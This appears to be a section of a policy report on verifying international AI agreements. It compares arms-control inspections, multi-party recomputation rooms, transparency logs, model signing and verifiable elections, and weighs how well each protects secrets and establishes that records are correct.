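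Inspectors who collect many states' secrets in one place give hackers a reason to target them. The Dutch government says Russia tried to hack the OPCW in April 2018. Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with a car boot containing equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The OPCW was then working on the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England and on a suspected gas attack in Douma, Syria. The Netherlands expelled the men, and Russia called their trip routine.

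The dispute over Douma came partly from inside the OPCW. In March 2019 an OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical there, probably chlorine. According to an internal engineering assessment that then leaked, two gas cylinders had more probably been placed by hand than dropped from the air, which would have made the Syrian government less likely to be responsible. Two former inspectors said that managers had suppressed dissent. The OPCW replied that the two had seen only part of the evidence and had broken its confidentiality rules. In 2023 another OPCW team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had probably dropped the cylinders. Syria and Russia rejected that conclusion.

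The later investigation was more thorough, and its conclusion deserves more weight than the leaked assessment. But outsiders had trouble judging the complaint about suppressed dissent, because the rules that protect an inspected state's secrets also hide the inspectors' internal arguments. Outsiders would have the same difficulty if an AI inspectorate's staff disagreed about a secret model.

### What has worked for decades

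These cases are not typical. IAEA inspectors routinely weigh nuclear material and check seals and cameras in dozens of countries, mostly without public dispute. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the strongest nuclear monitoring systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation. There were only a few such attempts, though, and undetected cheating would not appear in the record. The IAEA's older, weaker system repeatedly missed undeclared sites, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite it.

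States accept these visits partly because they can protect their secrets. Under a procedure called managed access, the host of a chemical weapons inspection may cover displays, log off computers and remove sensitive papers before inspectors enter. It may also limit inspectors to a few rooms, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it hid is unrelated to banned weapons.

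A state can also refuse individual IAEA inspectors. This lets it keep out suspected spies, but also the best inspectors. In September 2023, Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced inspectors assigned to the country, by Grossi's count.

Mixed teams make it harder for one country's agents to act unnoticed. UNMOVIC had a roster of trained inspectors from more than 50 countries, and it found that Iraq could not plausibly accuse all of its teams of hidden agendas. But mixing nationalities only helps if colleagues can see each other's work. The American engineer behind UNSCOM's relays disclosed so little that he clashed repeatedly with the commission's director of operations, an American colonel on loan whom Washington eventually recalled.

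Confidentiality rules limit who learns what. UNMOVIC planned to share the sites and timing of inspections only with staff who needed to know. Such rules discourage careless talk and let an employer punish leaks, but they do little to stop an agent whose own government will protect them.

### Would these defences protect model weights?

A thief who copies the design of a nuclear weapon still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants and usually years to make. Stolen weights work at once on any suitable set of chips, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original is still there. An inspectorate for AI therefore has to prevent leaks almost perfectly. Suppose that each inspector has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year. With 50 inspectors, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is

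1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39 percent.

The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented, but even that rate would be too high if one leak could make a developer lose its lead.

Managed access helps protect secrets. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of model weights, so a host can stop visitors from taking them by covering its screens and keeping out phones and storage drives. Inspectors can count chips and examine seals without logging in to anything.

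Inspectors' equipment is a greater risk to secrets than what the inspectors see. A hidden transmitter sending a million bits per second could leak a terabyte in about three months. If Gellman's sources are right, Iraqi technicians repeatedly dismantled the relays without finding the antennas. This supports the rule, from the network-tap design described earlier, that neither side should have to trust the other's electronics.

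Managed access is less useful when inspectors need to test a model than when they need to count chips. They could send the model questions while the host kept the weights on its own machines, but they would then need evidence that the right model was answering. Training methods are even harder to protect, because an expert can remember an idea after one conversation. Refusing suspect inspectors may not solve this, since most people who understand the leading models work, or have worked, for the companies that make them. UNMOVIC had the same problem with experts on biological weapons.

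Baker is fairly optimistic that AI inspections could threaten secrets no more than nuclear inspections do, if someone first develops secure ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Nobody has yet demonstrated a complete system of that kind.

### Who would accept Australia?

States could also look for inspectors from a country that isn't competing to lead in AI. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, published in September 2026, proposes that Australia help with verification. It argues that a country with no leading AI companies has no company of its own to favour and no advanced programme that could benefit from a rival's secrets. Australia also has experience with the treaty banning nuclear tests. In 1996 it rescued the treaty by taking the blocked text directly to the UN General Assembly, and it hosts 21 of the stations that monitor for such tests.

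The argument about secrets is weaker than it looks, because a country without a leading model could gain the most from stolen weights. Stealing them could save it years of work to catch up. Australia could also pass what it learned to the United States, its ally and Five Eyes intelligence partner. The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to trust Australia equally, and sees the country as one contributor to a multilateral body.

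American companies would probably accept Australian inspectors, since Anthropic has already agreed to joint safety evaluations with Australia's AI Safety Institute. That agreement would make a Chinese developer suspicious, because the developer would be opening its data centres to a partner of its American competitor. UNSCOM's history gives China another reason to hesitate. Butler, who led UNSCOM, was an Australian diplomat who had spent most of his career on arms control, and by Gellman's account the United States used the organisation without telling him.

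Each side could instead choose some of the neutrals. After the Korean War, the American-led UN Command picked Sweden and Switzerland to supervise the armistice, while North Korea and China picked Poland and Czechoslovakia. The UN Command soon complained that the Polish and Czechoslovak members were obstructing inspections in the North, and in 1956 it ended the inspections in the South.

Middle powers could more easily contribute work that others can check. The nuclear test-ban network has about 300 stations, so no state has to rely on Australia's readings alone. The Lowy Institute also suggests testing verification equipment in data centres in Australia, which has 160 of them. If an Australian team found a way to defeat a network tap, American and Chinese engineers could repeat the attack in their own laboratories.

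## Could rival states inspect each other instead?

If two rivals can't agree on a neutral inspector, they can inspect each other. The United States and China, for example, would each send their own inspectors to the other's data centres. Each side would then have to trust only its own people and equipment, rather than a third party.

Mutual inspection mainly addresses correctness. China would not have to wonder whether an Australian had misread a record or given in to pressure from Washington, because its own engineer would have read the record. Inspectors also help with binding because they examine the real building. Completeness is no easier to establish, since inspectors see only the sites the agreement lets them enter.

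Secrets are harder to protect when the inspectors work for a rival state. The host can hope that neutral inspectors will rarely break the rules by passing secrets to the rival, but it has to assume that the rival government will learn everything its own inspectors see. The host therefore has to restrict what those inspectors see without making their visit worthless.

### Living outside the factory gate

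The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. According to the US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), they declared 164 sites, 133 of them Soviet, and had destroyed 2,692 missiles by May 1991. Over 13 years, the United States carried out 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successor states 540. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) had already credited the Soviet side with 554, because the totals depend on what counts as an inspection.

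Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, and finally 10. A team had at most ten members and could stay for 24 hours. Both sides used their full quota of 60 in the first three years, according to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*.

Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors beside one of the other's missile plants to watch its gates day and night. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed city near the Urals. The plant there had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted missile with a very similar first stage. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains how the inspectors told the two missiles apart without entering the plant. They could weigh and measure any railcar big enough to hold an SS-20 and use an imaging device to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. The second stage of an SS-25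 was 20 cm longer than an SS-20's.

The Americans could also have eight missile canisters opened each year. This would have been a weak check on its own. If one canister in ten had held a banned missile, eight random openings would have had a 57 percent chance of finding one.

The inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, although the ban itself had no end date. A US team stayed at Votkinsk under another treaty, START, which gave Russia a similar right that it had not used (Arms Control Association, *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections*, 2001). The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, and the treaty collapsed in 2019, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It is uncertain whether continued inspections would have caught the missile, because inspectors mostly visited sites linked to older missiles.

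In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries also let each other measure a nuclear explosion. Soviet scientists measured an American underground test in Nevada in August, and American scientists measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk in September. One method used a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened showed how powerful the explosion was. The experiment covered only these two tests, but it helped the countries agree on how to verify a 1974 treaty that limited such tests to 150 kilotons. They ratified the treaty in 1990.

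### Counting warheads under a cover

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each side could make 18 inspections a year. In ten of these, the team could pick a missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors had to be able to count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

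The two sides carried out 328 inspections before pausing them in March 2020 because of Covid-19. That is about as many as the 324 they were jointly allowed over nine years.

US and Russian inspections under the New START treaty never resumed. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023) describes the dispute. When the United States asked to inspect a site in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites, saying that travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors out of America. The US government denied this. The treaty had a joint commission to settle such disputes, but Russia called off the commission's November meeting four days beforehand and refused to set a new date. In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, and the United States then stopped sending Russia much of its own data.

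Each government accused the other of breaking the treaty, and no neutral body had the job of deciding who was right. A treaty that relies on mutual inspection can still name an outside judge, but the parties then need to find one they both trust.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. The three countries had not begun negotiations on new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

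### Neighbours who still inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear sites for more than three decades. In 1991 they promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). The agency sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, which it says keeps the results impartial.

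ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 112 inspections and 61 visits to check facility designs in 2024. Inspections rose to 119 in 2025. Argentina and Brazil each name half of the agency's governing commission, and an Argentine and a Brazilian take turns as its head. The roughly 100 inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and the agency calls them in for particular missions. In October 2026, ABACC was training ten new Argentine inspectors.

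ABACC has lasted longer than either of the American-Russian inspection systems, but it works under easier conditions. Argentina and Brazil are not military adversaries, and neither has nuclear weapons to hide. The IAEA also joins the inspections, so the two countries don't rely on each other alone. Other countries, which might suspect the two of covering for each other, can look to the IAEA's conclusions.

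### A machine that answers only yes or no

If inspectors only need to count warheads, covering them is enough to protect their design. Confirming that a warhead is real requires measurements that could reveal its design, so engineers tried to build information barriers, devices that take in the secret measurements and show the inspector only a pass or a fail.

Sastre (1988), in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*, imagined a perfect inspector who examines an object, reports one bit of information and then forgets everything. CIVET would replace this inspector with a simple computer that has no permanent memory.

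1. The host keeps the device before the inspection and takes it apart to look for hidden transmitters.
2. While the inspectors watch, the host positions the sensors and loads the program. The inspectors keep the disks so that they can check the program later.
3. The device measures for a fixed time, so that the duration reveals nothing, and displays only the agreed result.
4. Both sides seal the device, and the inspectors take it home to check whether the host rigged it.

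The host gets to examine the device before it takes any measurements, because a leaked warhead design cannot be made secret again. The inspectors can wait, because learning a few days late that the host cheated does them little harm.

Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built a prototype in the early 1990s that measured gamma rays. Russian experts later studied it with the Americans, and *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) lists the possible tricks they identified. Someone could disguise a memory chip as an ordinary electrical component or hide a battery to power a transmitter. A cheating host could beam radiation through the wall, or put a radioactive label on a fake warhead to make the software pass it. The experts wanted guards to check even people's glasses and hearing aids.

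Sandia National Laboratories finished a rival system, TRIS, in 2001. It compares an object's gamma rays with those of a reference warhead, using only 16 numbers (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*). But the first version had a logic chip containing data that software could not authenticate, according to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*. Sandia completed a second version in 2011 and described a third in 2024 (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024, *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*).

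Even after three decades of such work, rivals jointly trust only very simple electronics, because no test can show that a complicated chip has no hidden function. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits. The two sides can cut open randomly chosen chips, but this helps only if they would recognise a sabotaged one.

Size makes the problem much worse. CIVET used a processor from a family introduced in 1982, whose first member had about 55,000 transistors, while an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion. Rerunning a leading model to check its answer takes billions of operations per token, so an information barrier for AI can't be as simple as one for warheads.

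### Three computers that have to agree

Cankaya's working paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, therefore proposes using at least three separate computers instead of one that everyone trusts. They would sit in the guarded room described earlier, where the prover's records are checked by recomputation. The prover would trust one, the verifier another and a third party the third. The computers would come from different suppliers and share as little software as possible, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

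1. The verifier sends in the fingerprints of the records it wants to check, over a link that carries signals only one way.
2. The prover supplies the matching data, and glass splitters give each computer the same copy.
3. Each computer confirms that the data matches the fingerprints, repeats the AI computation and tests whether it followed the rules.
4. The computers compare results, and a result leaves the room only if all of them agree.
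5. The prover's equipment retransmits the result at batched or random times, so that the timing carries no message. The verifier gets a copy of the retransmitted signal to confirm that the prover changed nothing.

If American and Chinese computers both show that a site ran only permitted models, each government can rely on its own machine alone. If the prover rigs its own computer to hide a violation, the verifier's computer will give a different result. The prover can also see everything the verifier's computer tries to send out.

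As with the network taps, the two sides jointly inspect only simple optical parts, which contain no software to tamper with. A one-way link can have a laser only at the sending end and a sensor only at the receiving end. The parties don't have to inspect each other's chips because the design assumes that a chip may produce false output and relies on the other chips' output to reveal this.

A party will find even its own chips hard to trust if they are powerful enough to run a leading model. The paper suggests that each party attach an ordinary AI server to a small, simple device of its own. The device gives the server the question but withholds the answer the prover recorded, so a rigged server can't repeat it. The device then compares the server's answer with the recorded one.

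The computers must also produce identical results, or checks would end in disagreement even when everyone is honest. Different chips round numbers differently, so Cankaya proposes software that imitates the original chip's arithmetic step by step. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion weights, but the software is slow.

### When the computers disagree

If the records match their fingerprints but the repeated computation gives a different answer, the prover may have lied about what it ran, or something may have broken. If the three computers give different answers, no result leaves the room and the parties investigate.

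Any party can therefore block a result. A prover running a forbidden model could make its own computer disagree, and the verifier would learn only that something had gone wrong. One failure might pass as a fault, but repeated failures would make the prover look guilty. The paper says the parties need an agreed procedure for deciding whether a failure was an accident or cheating, but it doesn't supply one. New START had a commission for disputes, but it couldn't resolve them once Russia stopped attending.

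The verifier can exploit disagreements too. Suppose it wants to know whether the prover uses a certain training method. It programs its computer to give a wrong result if the data shows signs of the method. The computers then disagree and the room releases nothing, so the verifier learns that the answer is yes, a leak of one bit.

A computer that remembered earlier checks could leak more by choosing which one to spoil. One failure among 1,000 checks could have happened in any of 1,000 places, which is enough to convey

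log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits.

Wiping the computers between checks, an approach similar to CIVET's, would limit this. Cankaya also proposes agreeing on a maximum fault rate, which can't be zero because computers sometimes fail.

These leaks matter because the verifier's computer handles the prover's weights and customers' data without encryption. The paper warns that leaking even a few bits could be serious. It suggests that the room might need only three racks of equipment, which would make it much easier to guard than a whole data centre. But it does not settle how to install the computers and supply them with data and electricity without creating new leaks.

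### Where a rival's inspectors are not enough

A country outside the pair gains little from this arrangement. After a short-notice INF inspection, both team leaders signed a report and each country kept a copy. If the United States and China inspected each other's data centres this way, India would have to take their word for the results. It might also suspect that both were breaking the limit and had agreed to keep quiet.

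India could join, but the number of inspections grows quickly as countries are added. Ten countries that all inspected one another would form 90 pairings of inspector and host. A guarded room with ten computers would give ten governments' machines access to the same secrets, and any one of them could block a result. Countries that stay outside also affect what the pair will accept. In 2023, the US national security adviser said that China's nuclear build-up would influence the limits America could agree with Russia, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*.

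The two sides also rarely have equally valuable secrets, so a leak would hurt the country with the better models more. The INF Treaty suggests that rivals can accept some imbalance. The Soviet Union let Americans monitor its plant at Votkinsk, which was assembling some of its most modern missiles, while Soviet inspectors monitored a plant in Magna, Utah, that had stopped making motors for a banned missile. But the Americans stayed outside the gate, whereas the proposed AI system would put the verifier's computer in the same room as the prover's secrets.

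Suspending inspections is more dangerous for AI than it was for missiles. During the almost six years that New START went without inspections, satellites could still monitor missile silos and submarine bases, but they can't show what a data centre is computing. The 60,000 hidden H100s in the earlier example would pass a limit of 10²⁶ operations in about 48 days, so a two-month suspension could be long enough for a forbidden training run. Network taps could keep recording after the inspectors left, but a government that expelled the inspectors could also disconnect the taps.

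Mutual inspection helps when a government protects its own companies. A national regulator might overlook a violation by a company it wants to succeed, whereas a rival's inspectors would want to find it. Cankaya's design assumes the worst case, in which each government works secretly with all its companies.

The same closeness makes the inspectors a greater risk to secrets. A government that learned a rival's training method could pass it to its own developers, who could use it straight away. ABACC chooses inspectors from the nuclear industry because they know the work. The AI equivalent would be OpenAI and DeepSeek engineers inspecting each other's data centres, which both companies would probably refuse to allow.

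## Can public append-only logs do part of the work?

Third countries can't watch two rivals' inspections, but they could make it hard for the rivals to rewrite the results. A transparency log is a public record. Its operator can add entries, but nobody can change or remove one unnoticed. If the United States and China logged a fingerprint of every inspection report, India could check later that a report was still the original, though not whether it was true.

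### Thirty hashes for a billion entries

Most such logs use a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator hashes each one, which gives h₁ to h₈, then hashes these in pairs, for example

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄).

The log hashes its entries, then hashes the results in pairs until a single hash is left, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root. The operator signs the root and the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint.

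To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the user three hashes, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈, instead of the other seven entries. The user hashes entry 3 to get h₃, combines it with h₄ to get h₃₄, combines that with h₁₂ to get h₁₂₃₄, and combines that with h₅₆₇₈ to get the root. If the root matches the checkpoint, entry 3 is in the log. Dahlberg, in *Transparency log verification algorithms*, describes such an inclusion proof as the fewest hashes a user needs to recompute the root from one entry.

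Every doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A billion entries is slightly less than 2³⁰, so the proof needs about 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or

30 × 32 = 960 bytes.

*Right to History* (2026) proposes recording the actions of AI agents in an append-only log. It reports that an older design needed 3 KB for 80 million events.

A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log still contains the older one unchanged. Suppose the user last checked the log when it had four entries and its root was h₁₂₃₄. The log now has eight entries, so the operator sends h₅₆₇₈, and the user checks that H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈) equals the new root. If the operator had altered entry 2, it would have no practical way to find a hash that made this check pass.

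### Two versions of the same log

Neither kind of proof stops an operator from keeping two logs. The operator could show a regulator a log in which entry 500 is a cautious model, and show customers a log in which entry 500 is a more dangerous model. Each log has its own root, and both kinds of proof work within it. The regulator and a customer would discover the fraud if they compared roots, but they may never be in contact.

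Independent witnesses can do the comparing for them. A witness remembers the last checkpoint it signed and signs a new one only if the operator proves that the two are consistent. Users then reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. Suppose there are five witnesses and users require four signatures. Two conflicting versions need eight signatures between them, and an honest witness signs only one version, so at least three of the five would have to cheat. In general, with *n* witnesses and *k* required signatures, the operator needs

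2*k* − *n*

dishonest witnesses. If users required only three signatures out of five, one would be enough.

A high threshold would let any two of the five witnesses stop the log by refusing to sign. Rival states would have to decide whether they worry more about deception or obstruction.

A witness sees only hashes, so it can do this work without learning what the entries contain. The internet company Cloudflare already does a similar job for WhatsApp by checking WhatsApp's log of its users' encryption keys.

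### How Symantec lost the browsers

The best evidence on how logs work in practice comes from web security. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a statement signed by a certificate authority that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers trust many certificate authorities, and in general any of them can issue a certificate for any website.

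In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates. Someone used a false Google certificate to spy on people in Iran. DigiNotar could not say for certain which certificates the intruders had made, and it soon went bankrupt.

The attack led to Certificate Transparency. As Educated Guesswork explains, the system aims to detect wrongly issued certificates, not prevent them. It works roughly as follows.

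1. The authority submits each certificate to public logs, which several independent organisations run.
2. Each log returns a signed and dated promise to include the certificate.
3. Many browsers reject a certificate that doesn't come with promises from at least two logs.
4. Website owners search the logs for certificates they didn't ask for.

In September 2015, Google searched the logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it as a test. Symantec's first internal review found 23 unauthorised test certificates. Anyone could check that count against the public logs, and Google found several more within a few minutes. A second review by Symantec found another 164, plus nearly 2,500 for domains that nobody had registered.

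After outsiders found further problems in 2017, the browser makers decided to gradually stop trusting Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold its certificate business, and by the end of 2018 Chrome rejected every certificate from Symantec's old system. The logs only supplied evidence. Symantec had to take it seriously because browsers could make its certificates worthless by rejecting them.

The system still has a gap, because a promise to log a certificate is weaker than proof that it is in the log. IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft internet standard, would close the gap by putting that proof in the certificate, along with signatures from outside checkers.

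### Twelve certificates that nobody noticed

Cloudflare runs a service at the address 1.1.1.1 that looks up the network addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in the public logs, but no one raised the alarm until September 2025, when three were still valid, according to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025).

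Cloudflare was among the companies best placed to notice the problem, since it runs its own logs and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. But its alerts didn't work for certificates issued to IP addresses, it hadn't switched them on for all its domains, and it had too many certificates to review by hand. Staff also misjudged the first two reports people sent in, before noticing a third on a public mailing list.

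Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing and had destroyed the keys, but Cloudflare had no way to verify this. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. An attacker would also have had to intercept users' traffic. Most major browsers and phones didn't trust Fina, though Microsoft's software did.

A log exposes misconduct only if someone checks it. In this case, it was partly luck that the certificates were in the logs at all. Most programs that use services like 1.1.1.1 don't require proof of logging, so they would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had left them out.

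### Signed models

Developers who publish their models' weights face a problem much like a website's, because users download the files from public collections where an attacker could replace them. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models of any size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The developer signs the model during training, and others check the signature whenever they upload the model, deploy it or build on it.

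The tool can use Sigstore, a service that ties each signature to the signer's online identity, so developers don't have to guard a secret key for years. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how Sigstore also records each signing in a public log called Rekor. If someone hijacked a company's account and signed a harmful model in its name, the company could find the entry in the log. But the tool also accepts ordinary keys, so a signed model may not appear there.

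*Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists swapped models and poisoned training data among the risks to users of open models. Users can detect a swapped model by checking its signature, but if somebody poisoned the training data before the developer signed the model, the signature will still be valid. Google (2025) states that the guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the machines that trained the model.

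*Atlas* (2025) goes further back and logs the datasets, the software and each step used to turn them into a model. This would let a user trace a model to its origins, to the extent that the people and machines that signed the entries recorded accurate information.

### Logs of the software behind an AI service

Apple uses a log to limit what it can do with its own customers' data. Its Private Cloud Compute service runs AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple logs the fingerprint of all the software that its servers run, and an iPhone encrypts a request only for servers whose attestation matches an entry in the log. In *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it. Faulty software could therefore handle requests for up to 90 days before outsiders could study it, but Apple couldn't later deny that it had existed.

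Apple also pays researchers who find important flaws, which gives people a reason to look. Miller knows of no such reward covering the smaller private inference providers.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company now keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service. The ledger is a small version of the chip inventory an AI agreement might need, though it doesn't cover other machines in the same building. Apple still hires an outside auditor to examine how it prepares its servers, so the ledger has not replaced human checks.

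Meta has a comparable system for AI features in WhatsApp, and it logs the models as well as the software. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) says that eligible researchers can inspect the programs, but the models and their standing instructions stay private. Only their fingerprints go to Cloudflare, which keeps the log and signs each entry. A footnote adds that this is a simple log, not a Merkle tree, so users depend more on Cloudflare's honesty than they would with consistency proofs and several witnesses.

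The security firm Trail of Bits found weaknesses in an earlier version. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the software images, which made them hard to review. The system also didn't enforce the separation between log entries for different components, and old entries never expired. The updated paper describes rules for separation and expiry. Approval for a model now lapses after some months, and approval for the basic server software lapses after some weeks.

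The provider NEAR AI records changes to its software on a public blockchain. *Is private inference real yet?* describes a client program that refuses to connect after a change until someone has reviewed and approved the new version. This requires a review of each change, but the reviewer can still miss a flaw. In the November break-in described earlier, the intruder exploited a weakness in approved software.

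### Forty fingerprints and twelve test reports

Suppose a developer with a secret model logs a commitment to its weights on 1 March. The entry gives the weights a public date. Attestation or a zero-knowledge proof can then link an answer produced in June to that entry, showing that it came from the same weights.

The entry doesn't show how the developer made the model or whether it is safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns of a considerable gap between recording a model's origins and outputs on a blockchain and having assurance that the model deserves trust. An entry doesn't even show that the file is a working model, since a file of random numbers has a fingerprint too.

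Unlike a commitment sent privately to one verifier, a log shows the public how many commitments a developer has made. Without that count, a developer could commit to many models and later reveal whichever one suited it. If the log contains 40 commitments from one year but the developer has published only 12 test reports, anyone can ask about the other 28. Most may be harmless drafts, but the developer has to explain them.

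Rivals can also use the number of entries to see how often the developer finishes a new version. The developer could hide this by adding a dummy entry every day, but then verifiers could infer nothing from the 28 unexplained entries. An agreement would have to choose between hiding the developer's pace and keeping unexplained entries informative, or let an inspector examine the dummies in private.

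Logs can also date other evidence, such as old proofs built on the weakened BN254 curve. An inclusion proof against a checkpoint that was widely witnessed before the attack would show that such a proof is older than the attack. The log's Merkle tree depends only on a hash function, so an attack on the curve would not affect it.

### Lies that leave evidence

A log gives strong assurance that its own records are correct, but none that the statements people enter are true. It binds a statement to a date and, with witnesses, ensures that everyone sees the same statement, but connecting the statement to a real machine requires attestation or an inspector. Because a log needs only fingerprints, it can protect secrets well, though it reveals the timing and number of entries. It does little to establish relevance, except that a developer who logs its test plan in advance can't change the questions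 afterwards without detection.

A log's completeness depends on someone refusing to deal with anything unlogged. Browsers reject unlogged certificates and iPhones reject unlogged servers, so companies have to log what they want to use. There is no similar check on a model that a developer runs only for its own researchers. Somebody would have to monitor the developer's data centres and treat any model missing from the log as a violation.

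A log falls between an intermediary and a proof. Somebody still operates it, and that operator can refuse an entry, delay it or switch off the server. But if the operator shows two people conflicting histories, anyone who obtains the signed checkpoints for both can prove the fraud. A corrupt auditor's false report doesn't contain such evidence. Rival states also wouldn't have to agree on an honest operator, because each could act as a witness and keep its own copy. The fingerprints for a billion entries take up 32 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

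## What do elections show about proofs, observers and audits?

An election must count votes correctly while keeping them secret. Countries and associations have used mathematical proofs, human observers and audits of paper records to do this, so elections are one of the few fields where all three have a track record.

### Adding up votes that nobody can read

End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters check that the count includes their votes without anyone learning how they voted. Helios, a free online voting system, works roughly as follows.

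1. Several trustees jointly create a public key for encrypting votes. Each keeps a share of the matching private key.
2. The voter's computer encrypts the vote, adds a zero-knowledge proof that the vote is valid, and shows the voter a short fingerprint of the encrypted ballot.
3. The voter can now cast the ballot or challenge it. After a challenge, the computer has to reveal the random number it used, and the voter can confirm with other software that the ballot contained the right vote. The voter then discards that ballot and makes a new one.
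4. The organisers publish every encrypted ballot on a public board, and voters look for their fingerprints there.
5. Anyone can combine the encrypted ballots into an encrypted total. The trustees decrypt only this total and publish a proof that they did so correctly.

The last step works because some kinds of encryption let people add numbers they cannot read. Say that a vote *v* is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The voter's computer picks a random number *r* and publishes the pair

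(*g*ʳ, *g*ᵛ × *h*ʳ),

where *g* and *h* are public numbers. When someone multiplies these pairs together, the powers add up. The result is (*g*ᴿ, *g*ⱽ × *h*ᴿ), where R is the sum of the random numbers and V is the number of yes votes. Without the proof in step 2, a voter could encrypt 1,000 instead of 1.

In other systems, several servers take turns shuffling the ballots and re-encrypting them, so that nobody can match the new list to the old one. Each server also proves that it changed no votes. The authorities can then decrypt the votes one by one.

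Neither method shows who was entitled to vote. If officials add ballots for 5,000 people who stayed at home, the proofs will still be valid. Somebody has to compare the ballots with the list of people who voted.

### How many voters check?

Few voters use the checks that verifiable voting systems offer. Since 2013, Estonia's internet voters have been able to use a phone to confirm that the server received the right vote, and about 3 to 5 percent did so in the elections up to 2019. When the small city of Takoma Park, Maryland, used an end-to-end verifiable system in 2009, fewer than 5 percent of voters looked up their ballot online.

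Checks by a small share of voters can be enough to expose large-scale fraud. If 5 percent of voters check and a cheat alters 100 votes, the chance that none of the affected voters checks is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The calculation assumes that the cheat cannot predict who will check, that voters who notice a problem report it, and that officials believe them.

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (Bernhard et al., 2020) describes a mock election in which 241 people used machines that printed one wrong choice on every ballot. Without special prompting, 40 percent of voters looked over the printout and 6.6 percent told a poll worker that something was wrong. More people noticed when poll workers asked them to check the printout against a written list. In a real election, officials might well blame a few complaints on voters' mistakes, because voters can't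 prove which button they pressed.

### False proofs that passed

Voters who check their ballots still depend on the proofs being sound. In 2019, Swiss Post wanted approval to offer a new online voting system, built by the Spanish company Scytl, to all voters in participating cantons. Each voter would receive a sheet by post with a secret code for every option. After voting, they would see the code for the option the server had received and compare it with the sheet, so they would notice if an infected computer had changed their vote. A series of servers would then shuffle the votes.

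Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, showed that one of these servers could change votes and still produce a shuffle proof that passed. The proof relied on commitments which, for a single value *a*, look like this:

*c* = *H*ʳ × *G*ᵃ.

The server must not be able to commit to one value and later reveal another, and this holds only if nobody knows the power *e* for which *G* = *H*ᵉ. Suppose the server knows that *e* is 5. It commits to *a* = 2 with *r* = 3, which gives *H*³⁺¹⁰ = *H*¹³. Later it can claim that *a* was 1 and *r* was 8, because *H*⁸⁺⁵ is also *H*¹³.

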